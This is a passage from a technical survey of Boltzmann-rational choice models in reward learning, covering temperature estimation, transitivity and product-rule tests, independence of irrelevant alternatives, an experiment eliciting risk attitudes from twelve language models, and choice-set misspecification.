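The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases. In one test, the person gave demonstrations while undervaluing later rewards and paying too much attention to extreme ones. They measured regret, scaled so that 0 means the robot does as well as with the true reward function and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. For people who were too optimistic about what would happen, fitting β made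 no difference. A lower β makes the analyst trust biased feedback less, which can limit the damage, but it doesn't reveal the direction of the bias.

The evidence from real people is much thinner. Seven participants each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02), which participants had to give at six steps per second with slippery controls. The improvement was clearest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), though the 35 trials were not independent because they came from only seven people. Fitting β did not significantly improve inference from comparisons alone (p = 0.34). Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to people making few mistakes in comparisons, so the study supports fitting β for hard tasks more than for simple binary questions.

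One of their arguments for low values of β relies on a mistaken proof that, if a person never errs, the true reward function is always among those that make her answers most probable, whatever β the analyst assumes. Suppose she picks A, whose true reward is 0.1 higher than B's. At β = 1, that gap gives her answer a probability of 0.525, but a gap of 1 gives it 0.731. Her answer does favour every positive gap over every negative one, at any β above zero.

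The argument about mistakes is sound. If A is better than B by 3 and the person picks B, the model with the true gap assigns that answer a probability of 0.047 at β = 1, but only about 10⁻¹³ at β = 10. At β = 10, a single mistake therefore nearly rules out the true gap.

### When the temperature varies between comparisons

So far β has been the same for every question. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lets it vary with how much attention the person gives to the relevant difference between the options. Suppose A wins 52% of the time. The options may be almost equally good, with a gap of 0.08 and β = 1. Or B may be a fluent but misleading reply, with a gap of 2 that most readers miss, so β is only 0.04. The log-odds are 0.08 in both cases. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general distinguish such cases, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product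 of β and the gap.

Unequal temperatures can even reverse the fitted order. Here is a version of Xing's example with three options whose true utilities are 2, 1 and 0:

| Pair | True gap | β | Log-odds | Share for the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

The majority is right about every pair, but with 100 answers per pair, B wins 45 + 88 = 133 times and A only 115. When every pair gets the same number of answers, the usual fit with a single β gives the higher utility to the option with more wins, so it ranks B first, and more answers in the same proportions will not correct this.

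In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two language models, Xing finds cycles in the log-odds that are too large to be sampling noise. Varying attention could cause them, but so could differences in taste, since the votes pool many people. In a second dataset, of perceptual judgements, the steepness of the curve linking the size of a difference to people's choices varied sixfold from person to person, which is more direct evidence that β varies.

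To correct for a varying β, the analyst needs information from outside the answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gets it from a language model that judges how likely each chosen response is to reflect a cognitive bias. One such bias leads people to think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The more biased a choice looks, the lower its β, on a scale from 0 to 1.

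An experiment compared a varying β with fixed values on questions that had one correct response and one biased response. In the training data, simulated people preferred the biased response three times out of four. A language model trained with the varying β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the figure fell to about 1.7%.

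The fixed values could not have corrected the error. If three answers in four favour the biased response, its fitted reward is higher than the correct response's by (ln 3)/β, so changing β changes the size of the error but not its direction. If biased answers instead get β = 0.1 and correct answers get β = 1, the best fit puts the correct response ahead by about 1.6. The correct response comes out ahead whenever the β for correct answers is more than three times the β for biased answers, because this outweighs the three-to-one majority.

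This β is a weight on each answer, not a temperature. Both possible answers to a question share the same temperature, so their probabilities add up to 1. With a gap of 1, if β is 1 for the answer "A" and 0.1 for the answer "B", the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.475, which add up to 1.21.

The correction also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, performance was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed-β training. The gain was at most one point for the four types it detected with less than 55% accuracy. Horter and colleagues are too generous in describing the method as working without privileged information about the bias, since they used a small set of labelled examples to correct the judge and chose the settings of the β formula by how well those settings separated correct answers from biased ones.

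### Agents that are still learning

Someone who has just started watching films may choose badly because she doesn't yet know what she likes. Suppose she makes 100 choices between thrillers and comedies without knowing which is better, then 100 more after learning that thrillers are better by 1. At T = 1, she picks a thriller 50% of the time at first and 73% later, or 61.5% overall. An analyst who pools the answers gets log-odds of 0.47. If he knows the gap is 1, he will conclude that her temperature is 2.1. After 800 more choices, the pooled log-odds are 0.89, and the effect of her early ignorance is mostly gone.

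*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows when this kind of pooling works. The learner makes Boltzmann choices based on its current reward estimates, which converge on the true rewards. The analyst computes each action's share of past choices, converts the shares to log-odds and divides by β. If the learner's average error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices, the analyst's average error shrinks almost as fast. The guarantee weakens when some action is very rare, for the same reason that lopsided pairs need many answers.

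β must stay constant, and the analyst must know its value because a wrong one rescales all the estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that some learners reveal much less. A no-regret learner's average shortfall from the best action shrinks to zero. If it always takes the same action, that action may be far better than the others or exactly as good, so its choices can reveal a best action but generally not the differences in reward between actions. A Boltzmann learner reveals more because it keeps making mistakes after it has learned the rewards.

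### A language model's decoding temperature

Language models have a setting that is also called temperature, written τ here, which the user chooses when sampling text. The model gives each possible next token a score, z. The sampler then picks each token with probability proportional to exp(z/τ). If the answer is a single token, "A" or "B", then

log-odds of "A" over "B" = (z_A − z_B)/τ

When a language model answers A or B with a single token, sampling at temperature τ divides the log-odds between the two answers by exactly τ, even if other tokens are possible. This does not hold in general for answers of several tokens. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so a model that picked A over B 73% of the time now does so 88% of the time. Its scores haven't changed, so the more consistent answers are not evidence that it has become more rational.

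If the model's scores follow the Boltzmann formula with a gap of d and a temperature of T, a sampling temperature of τ gives log-odds of d/(Tτ). The experimenter knows τ, so she can multiply by it to recover d/T, but T remains unknown. Without this correction, gaps measured at τ = 0.5 will be twice as wide as gaps measured on the same model at τ = 1. Answers that obey the product rule at one τ obey it at every τ, so checking the rule cannot detect the difference. Lowering τ increases position bias by the same factor as the gaps, so it doesn't remove the bias.

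The correction by τ fails if the experimenter adds up several tokens that count as the same letter. Suppose two versions of "A" each have probability 0.365 at τ = 1, and "B" has 0.27. The log-odds are 1.0, but at τ = 0.5 they are 1.3 instead of 2.0, because the sampler sharpens the probabilities of the two versions separately. Samplers that discard unlikely tokens can also turn a 95% preference into a unanimous one. Reading the token probabilities at τ = 1, where the interface allows it, avoids both problems.

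## Testing whether the answers fit, with an experiment on twelve language models

A computer can fit utilities to almost any set of answers, including those of an agent with no stable preferences. Before relying on the gaps between the fitted utilities, an experimenter should run checks that a Boltzmann chooser would pass and other agents might fail.

### Cycles

If a Boltzmann agent picks A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, it must also pick A over C more than half the time. Its individual answers sometimes form a cycle by chance, so the test looks at majorities. If most answers favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, that is a sign that the model doesn't fit, provided each majority is too large to be luck. This condition is needed because even when all three pairs are exactly tied, the majorities in a sample form a cycle about a quarter of the time.

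This condition, which He and Natenzon call weak transitivity, has two stricter versions. Suppose an agent picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time.

| Condition | Share required for A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | above 60% |
| Strong transitivity | above 80% |
| Product rule | 86% |

Strong transitivity holds if the choice probability is an increasing function of the utility gap. Choice probabilities fit Halff's model, in which each pair has its own temperature, exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. A review cited by He and Natenzon found that choices often satisfy the weak and moderate conditions but frequently violate the strong one. In one of He and Natenzon's examples, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle barely makes the child more likely to choose it over the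 pony, but the child immediately picks the bicycle with the bell over the one without.

If only strong transitivity fails, Halff's model may fit the answers. If weak transitivity fails, no single set of utilities can explain the majority choices, and the experimenter should look for several sets. For example, an agent that follows each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

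*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* finds such failures in seven open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. The researchers measured how far each set of three options fell short of strong transitivity. They then compared the average shortfall with what sampling noise would produce if the answers came from a single ranking and an increasing curve of any shape. The shortfalls were too large to be explained by noise, even within a single prompt wording and order of presentation. For instance, when GPT-OSS 20B had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

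The paper's remedy is a mixture model, in which each answer comes from one of several sets of utilities. This model often predicted held-out answers better than a single set did. But mixing can't fully explain the violations of strong transitivity, because Gemma 4 31B's answers violated it in all four tasks, and in three of them the fitted mixture had only one set of utilities. Testing strong transitivity alone also can't distinguish several rankings from one ranking with a different temperature for each pair. A cycle of majorities like GPT-OSS 20B's rules out the single ranking, because changing a pair's temperature never reverses its majority.

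### The product rule with sampling error

Answers without cycles can still violate the product rule, under which the log-odds of picking A over C equal the log-odds of picking A over B plus those of picking B over C. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions on each of three pairs, and picks A over B, B over C and A over C 73% of the time each. Under the rule, the first two rates imply that the agent should pick A over C about 88% of the time.

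1. The log-odds for each pair are ln(73/27) = 0.995.
2. The rule requires log-odds of 0.995 + 0.995 = 1.989 for A over C, so the observed 0.995 falls short by 0.995.
3. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.225. The three are independent, so the shortfall has a standard error of √3 × 0.225 = 0.39.
4. The shortfall is 2.55 standard errors. Chance would produce a miss at least this large, in either direction, in about 1% of experiments.

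This agent probably violates the rule. The agent in the earlier three-option example, with shares of 73%, 73% and 80%, falls short by only 0.60 with a standard error of 0.40, which could easily be chance. A test with 100 answers per pair is weak. An 80% chance of detecting a true shortfall of 0.5 at the usual 5% level would require about 480 answers per pair at shares near these.

Testing every set of three separately causes a different problem, because ten options make 120 sets, and about six would fail at the 5% level even for a perfect Boltzmann agent. A single test on all the answers avoids this. The experimenter calculates the log-likelihood twice, once with the fitted utilities and once with a separate probability for each pair, and doubles the difference. With ten options, the second model has 45 free parameters and the first has nine, so if the Boltzmann model is correct, the doubled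 difference averages about 36 and exceeds 51 only 5% of the time. In the three-pair example, the second model has one more free parameter than the first, and the doubled difference is 6.6. A difference at least that large would again have a probability of about 1% if the Boltzmann model were correct.

These probabilities are approximate and can be inaccurate when there are few answers or when one option in a pair is almost always chosen. The experimenter can instead simulate many sets of answers from the fitted utilities, refit the model to each set, and count how often the doubled difference is at least as large as in the real data.

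Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, work out how sensitive any such test can be. With n options and k answers for every pair, the smallest typical departure per pair that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Doubling the number of options therefore helps as much as doubling the repeats, but it requires about four times as many answers in total, rather than twice as many. They also show that a departure as small as order 1/√n is enough for the fitted utilities to rank the options differently from a simple count of wins.

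The direction of the error suggests where to look for its cause. If A is chosen over C less often than predicted, the experimenter might suspect pairs that differ in difficulty, a pool of agents with different tastes, or random slips. If A is chosen more often than predicted, she should check whether she pooled answers from both orders without correcting for position bias. Makur and Singh describe the same problem in sports, where a model with one skill score per team can't represent home advantage.

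### Too much or too little variation over repeats

The standard errors above are valid only if each answer is an independent draw. To check this, the experimenter can collect the repeats in batches, such as separate sessions or prompt wordings, and compare the number of "A" answers in each. Suppose the overall share of "A" is 73% and there are 20 batches of ten answers. If the draws were independent, the counts would have a variance of about 2.0, and the observed variance would fall between roughly 0.9 and 3.4 in 95% of experiments.

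A higher variance means that answers within a batch resemble each other, perhaps because the agent repeats itself or the wording affects its choice. If the variance is 4.0, twice the expected value, every standard error should be about 1.4 times as large. If this holds for all three pairs in the product-rule test, the test's standard error rises from 0.39 to 0.56. The miss is then only 1.8 standard errors, so the violation becomes doubtful. If the batches differ because they come from different people or wordings, the experimenter can fit each group separately.

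A variance below the range suggests the agent is balancing its answers. If the variance stays low even when the agent can't remember its earlier answers, the Boltzmann formula may still describe the average share but not the sequence of answers.

This check can't detect every mixture of rankings. An agent that draws a new ranking for each answer produces independent answers with a fixed probability, as a Boltzmann agent does, so only comparisons across pairs can reveal the mixture.

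### The shape of the curve

The link function is the curve that turns a utility gap into a choice probability, such as the logistic curve in the Boltzmann model or the cumulative normal curve in Thurstone's. Suppose several options are evenly spaced in utility, and the agent picks the better of two neighbouring options 73% of the time.

| Steps apart | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
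| 1 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The curves predict nearly the same answers on close pairs but different rates of mistakes on wide ones. At four steps, the logistic curve predicts over twice as many mistakes. Even if the experimenter knows the 73% exactly, they need nearly 8,000 answers at two steps to have an 80% chance of telling the curves apart, but only about 800 at four. Wide pairs are therefore best for testing the curve, although they are poor for measuring utilities.

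When the data can't show whether the logistic or the normal curve fits better, the experimenter can fit both and see whether her conclusion changes. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, call these curves convenience assumptions that researchers rarely test. They consider a weaker assumption, that a wider gap between two options gives a more lopsided choice. Under that assumption alone, we can still infer the order of the options and the order of the gaps, but not the exact ratios between gaps.

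In one example, a shopper who likes risk and one who dislikes it compare three promotions: a 10% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40, and $25 for certain. Both rank the certain $25 first and the $100 gamble last, and both see a wider gap between the two gambles than between the $40 gamble and the certain $25. On the weaker assumption, no number of answers can distinguish these shoppers. Fitting a curve can distinguish them because the gap between the gambles is about nine times the other gap for the shopper who likes risk, but only about 1.1 times for the one who dislikes it. With enough answers, the fit may return a narrow interval for a shopper's attitude to risk, but that interval doesn't include uncertainty about the curve itself.

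An experimenter who can change the temperature can run another test. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that when only the temperature changes, a Boltzmann agent's log-odds must all change by the same factor. Suppose a person with plenty of time picks the better option 88% of the time in one pair and 73% in another, which are log-odds of 2 and 1. If the first figure drops to 73% when she is in a hurry, her log-odds for that pair have halved, so the second figure must drop to 62%. The experimenter can use one pair to measure the new temperature and every other pair to test the model. Changing a language model's sampling temperature doesn't test the model of choice when the answer is a single token, because the sampler scales all the log-odds by the same factor by construction.

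### Random slips

Sometimes an agent answers without considering the options, for example because it pressed the wrong key. Suppose it does so at a rate s and is then equally likely to give either answer. The probability of choosing A becomes

P(A) = s/2 + (1 − s) / (1 + exp(−d/T))

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses this formula because models that are reluctant to choose sometimes state that they are picking at random. With a slip rate of s, P(A) can't exceed 1 − s/2, however wide the gap in utility between the options. An analyst who leaves slips out of the model will attribute them to temperature. The table shows the result for a slip rate of 4% and a true temperature of 1.

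| Utility gap d | P(A) without slips | P(A) with slips | Apparent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 93.4% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 97.4% | 1.39 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98.0% | 2.06 |

At a gap of 5, slips reduce the log-odds from 5 to 3.6, so T appears to be 1.4. Slips show up as an apparent temperature that rises with the gap. They also break the product rule. If A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 3, the log-odds with slips are 2.7 for each pair. These should add up to 5.3 for A over C, but the log-odds for that pair are only 3.8.

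Slips can also make one curve look like another. When the options are four steps apart, an agent that follows the normal curve and slips 2.3% of the time picks the better option 98.2% of the time, the same rate as an agent that follows the logistic curve and never slips. The experimenter therefore has to estimate the slip rate and the curve together, using gaps of several sizes.

Psychophysicists, who study how people perceive stimuli, call slips lapses. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* notes that lapses squeeze the curve vertically without otherwise changing its shape. *Psychophysical measurements in children* points out that an analyst can't identify individual lapses from the data but can tell how common they are from the curve's ceiling. A lapse rate of 5%, for example, gives a ceiling of 97.5%. The analyst can also fit the lapse rate as another unknown. *Enhancing simulations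 with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* does this by letting the ceiling fall as low as 90%.

Another remedy is to include catch trials, which are questions so easy that any error is almost certainly a slip. With 200 of them and a slip rate of 4%, we expect only four errors, so the estimated rate has a standard error of about two percentage points. The utility gap between the options also has to be far wider than T, because a Boltzmann agent that never slips still chooses the worse option nearly 5% of the time when the gap is 3T. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that errors on the easiest question in an experiment may mean that the question wasn't easy enough.

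### Twelve language models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster applied checks of this kind to twelve language models that were available in June 2026, none of which reasoned before answering. Each question was a one-token choice between two investment portfolios, with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. The prompt gave no goal, so that the answers would show each model's default attitude to risk.

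Buchanan and Foster assume that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − ρ(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The number ρ (they write it β) measures risk aversion. It is positive for a model that dislikes risk and zero for one that looks only at return. The log-odds of choosing A are then κ times the difference in V, where the scale κ says how strongly the model's answers respond to utility. One unit of V is worth one percentage point of return when ρ is zero, and this choice of units lets the answers determine κ. Its inverse, 1/κ, is the temperature in those units.

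They estimated κ and ρ in two ways:

- For seven open-weight models, they read the logits, the scores that the model gives to each token, for 680 pairs in both orders. They corrected the log-odds for position and ran a linear regression on the differences in μ and in μ² + σ². The first slope is κ, and minus the second slope divided by the first is ρ.
- For five closed models, they sampled each of 400 pairs 20 times in each order, or 16,000 answers per model. They fitted the same two slopes by maximum likelihood, with a constant to absorb position bias.

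Suppose portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The fitted formula gives B an advantage of 5.1 units for Gemma 4 and 2.2 for Ministral 3. Multiplying by each model's κ gives log-odds of 7.6 and 0.22, so Gemma 4 picks B over 99.9% of the time and Ministral 3 only 55% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the scale κ rather than the attitude to risk.

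They also calculated six indices, each of which is 1 for perfect behaviour:

- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the listed letters.
- Reflexivity measures how evenly the model splits its answers when both portfolios are identical.
- Monotonicity is the share of pairs in which the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- Continuity is the share of gradual paths, from a portfolio worse than a reference to one better than it, along which the model's preference switches.
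- Transitivity is the share of sets of three in which A beats B, B beats C and A also beats C.
- The IIA index, for independence of irrelevant alternatives, measures how little the odds between A and B change when the menu gains a third portfolio that is clearly worse than both.

Monotonicity and continuity were perfect for all twelve models.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | Scale κ | Risk aversion ρ |
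|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
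| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

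Every model was risk averse, and cycles were rare. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity, 0.857. Some of its cycles may be sampling noise, because Buchanan and Foster asked it each of these questions only 25 times in each order. If it has a 57% chance of choosing one option each time, it will choose the other in a majority of the 50 answers about one time in eight.

Perfect monotonicity is a weak test, since a model passes if it gives the better portfolio just over half of the probability. But the preferences on these pairs were strong. When one portfolio was plainly better, no open-weight model's choice depended on position in any of 1,260 pairs. Choices depended on position 14% of the time when the portfolios traded return against risk, and 42% of the time when they had nearly equal utility.

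Position bias is weaker in ordinary questions than the near-zero reflexivity scores suggest. Qwen 3 14B's score of 0.001 implies log-odds of about 7.6 between two labels for the same portfolio, but its average bias across the 680 pairs used for estimation was 1.4. Asking models to reason before answering increased the bias in the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, including Llama 3.1 8B, where it rose from 0.17 to 2.6.

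### How well the Boltzmann model fits these models

Buchanan and Foster correctly describe the softmax rule for picking a token as an exact random utility model, but the evidence for stable utilities has to come from whether different questions agree. None of the six indices tests the product rule, and the transitivity index checks only which option wins each pair. For the open-weight models, they could have tested the rule without sampling error by adding up the logit gaps. They did use the rule in a later training experiment, where one penalty was for log-odds that don't add up.

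The fit of the utility formula is indirect evidence for the product rule. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variance in the open-weight models' log-odds, so the rule must hold roughly for these pairs. But the pairs came from an algorithm that favours large differences between portfolios. With randomly chosen pairs, the formula explained only 48% to 71% of the variance, and the scale κ was 7% to 47% higher for all seven models. A Boltzmann chooser with the assumed utility would have the same κ on both sets of pairs. The difference may arise because the log-odds rise less steeply when the utility gap is wide. Random slips can't be the cause, because the researchers read these log-odds directly from the logits.

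The estimates of risk aversion also depend on the wording. Ministral 3 was the most risk averse of the twelve, at 0.011, but its estimate was 0.004 under two other wordings of the same questions. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.009 under the original wording, and 0.0002 and 0.006 under the other two. Changing the wording can therefore change a single model's estimate by as much as the nearly fourfold variation between models that Buchanan and Foster emphasise, or more. The sign is more robust, since all seven open-weight models had positive estimates under every wording.

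To check their method, Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have a known attitude to risk, then estimated it from pairs that were not in the training data. They recovered 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, errors of 13% and 1.3%. These errors are small in practice, and the results are good evidence that the estimator works when the formula is right. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report would put the targets outside those intervals, about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates.

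### Reading the IIA index

The weakest result overall was for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). IIA matters most for menus of more than two options, but the index also affects how we should compare these models. Buchanan and Foster calculate it as 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the log-odds of A over B when the third portfolio appears. Since the log-odds are κ times the difference in utility, a low index can mean either that the third portfolio changed this difference a lot or that a large κ magnified a small change.

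Dividing by κ removes this effect. For Gemma 4, an index of 0.122 corresponds to a D of 2.73, and 2.73/1.482 is about 1.8 units of utility. The table repeats the calculation for three other models.

| Model | IIA index | Change in log-odds | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.1 |
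| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best index of the twelve models and Gemma 4 the worst, but the order reverses when we measure the change in utility. Llama's odds hardly change because its answers respond weakly to utility.

The changes in the last two columns are rough estimates from the published averages, and Buchanan and Foster don't report them. Converting an average index back into a change in log-odds understates the average change, especially when some pairs change much more than others. Correcting for this could even remove the reversal. For example, if the third portfolio left 12% of Gemma 4's pairs unchanged and shifted the rest by 7 in log-odds, the average index would still be 0.122, but the average change in utility would be about 4.2. Checking this would require the results for individual pairs.

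Sampling noise also lowers the index for the Claude and GPT models, because the formula counts a change in either direction as a failure. If D has a standard error of 0.3, a model that satisfies IIA perfectly would still have an average index of about 0.88.

Buchanan and Foster's training experiment shows how much the scale can affect the index. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B with the same attitude to risk but with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, and the index was 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 respectively. If the change in utility had stayed the same, the larger scale alone would have lowered the index to about 0.80 at κ = 4. The rest of the fall occurred because the third portfolio changed the utilities more, by about 0.28 units at κ = 4 compared with 0.10 at κ = 1. An index at a single scale can't separate these two effects, so it helps to report the change in utility as well.

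## Larger menus, continuous actions and sequences: why the model does not carry over

An agent can answer every two-option question exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts and still depart from the softmax formula when it chooses among three options. The formula for larger menus relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which two-option answers cannot test. Under IIA, which restates Luce's choice axiom in terms of odds, the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed.

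### From two options to three

Pitis proves that with three or more actions, IIA leaves only the exponential form. He requires that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on the menu, and that the better of two actions always gets the higher probability (monotonicity). Write f(x) for the odds on an action over one that is worse by x. The product rule led to the equation f(x) · f(y) = f(x + y), and on a menu of three IIA leads to the same one. Two steps show why f must then be exponential:

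1. Setting y equal to x gives f(2x) = f(x)². Repeating the step gives f(nx) = f(x)ⁿ for any whole number n, so the value of f(1) determines f at every fraction. For example, f(1/2) must be the square root of f(1).
2. Monotonicity makes f(x) greater than 1 for every positive x, so f always increases. It therefore cannot jump about between the fractions, and f(x) must be f(1) raised to the power x. That is exp(βx), with β = ln f(1).

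Thurstone's normal curve satisfies IIA on menus of two but fails on a menu of three. It gives the better option a 73% chance of being chosen when two options are one step apart and 89% when they are two steps apart, which are odds of 2.70 and 8.07. Suppose A is one step above B, and B is one step above C. Under IIA, the odds of A over C would have to be 8.07, from comparing them directly, and also 2.70 × 2.70 = 7.31, from comparing each with B.

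The Boltzmann formula can be derived from Gumbel errors. According to a 1977 result by John Yellott, which Pitis cites, these are the only independent and identically distributed errors that satisfy IIA when there are three or more options.

Sensible policies can fail the condition. Thompson sampling, a common way for a learning agent to explore, draws one plausible value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. In Pitis's example, A is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, and B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. A has the higher draw in three of the four combinations, so the odds on A over B are 3 to 1. Adding an action C worth exactly 3 lowers those odds to 2 to 1, because C wins when A draws 2 and B draws 0. The problem is also detectable from two-option choices in this example. A and B each tie with C, so the product rule requires A to tie with B, but A is favored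 3 to 1.

### Duplicates

An agent's two-option answers can fit the model perfectly even when the model fails on a larger menu. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and chooses each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. She splits evenly on every pair, so her answers satisfy the product rule, with equal utilities for all three options. The softmax formula therefore predicts that, offered all three, she will choose each a third of the time, which raises the share of bus trips from a half to two thirds. She will probably keep driving half the time and divide the rest between the buses. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA.

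Pitis gives a version for language models. A model chooses among eleven replies of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax formula gives the ten paraphrases 91% of the probability in total and the one distinct reply 9%. For the distinct reply to have an even chance against the ten, its utility would have to be higher by T · ln 10, or about 2.3T. The formula also produces errors when it is used to infer utilities from choices. If a model gives the distinct reply half the time, an analyst who applies softmax to all eleven replies will conclude that the distinct one is better than each paraphrase by 2.3T, although a two-option question would show a tie.

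This problem arises in any model of movement, because paths have countless near-copies. *LESS is More* (2020) starts with one path to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, both equally good, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there, cuts the predicted probability of going left to 0.25.

The Boltzmann model can also fail when the added option is not a near-copy of an existing one. In the previous section's portfolio experiment, adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two changed the odds between those two in all seven open-weight models.

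### Options the agent never considered

An analyst knows the menu when she asks a two-option question, but she has to guess it when she learns from ordinary behaviour. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

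Suppose T is 1 and the robot thinks the flashy pack is either better or worse by 1. Her purchase multiplies the robot's odds on "better" by e, about 2.7. The correct multiplier is 1, because in either case she would have bought the only pack she saw.

Freedman and her co-authors ran simulations on four grids containing lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration from the set available to her, and a robot inferred from it how much she disliked lava and delay. The robot sometimes assumed the wrong set. The researchers measured the resulting harm as regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right set, so negative regret means that the mistake helped.

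| Where the best demonstration is | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret over 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Part of the person's set | 0.04 |
| In both sets | The person's set and more | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Overlaps with the person's set | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | The person's set and more | 0.228 |
| Only in the robot's set | Overlaps with the person's set | 2.059 |

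The median was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the set did not change what the robot did. The large mean in the last row depends heavily on one run with a regret of 24.7, without which it would be about 1.1. That is still far above the others, because the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose she has only two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set omits the route she rejected and contains only routes that are shorter and cross less lava than hers, the robot will conclude that she wants long routes through lava.

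Freedman and colleagues therefore recommend that robots assume a large set of options. This rules out the worst case, since a set that includes everything the person could have done also includes what she rejected. But it doesn't prevent the peanut mistake, where the robot's set was already larger than the shopper's. In another of their simulations, the regret was 0.666 when the person considered only routes that ended at the goal but the robot assumed she had considered others too.

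People may also overlook an option because they choose among skills rather than single movements. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe someone who crosses a city by taxi after considering only a taxi and walking. Borrowing a friend's bicycle would have been faster, but she didn't consider it, so an analyst shouldn't conclude that she enjoys taxis. Their method assumes a Boltzmann choice among skills that may each take many steps, and adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of skills that could have produced the observed movements. It predicted the goals of people playing an online game, Wikispeedia, much better than a model without skills. The analyst needs at least a rough idea of which skills people have, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially.

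### Continuous actions

When an agent chooses a steering angle or a sum of money, each exact value has probability zero. The softmax formula must then give a density, which is a probability per unit of some quantity, and the analyst must choose that quantity. This is called choosing a base measure.

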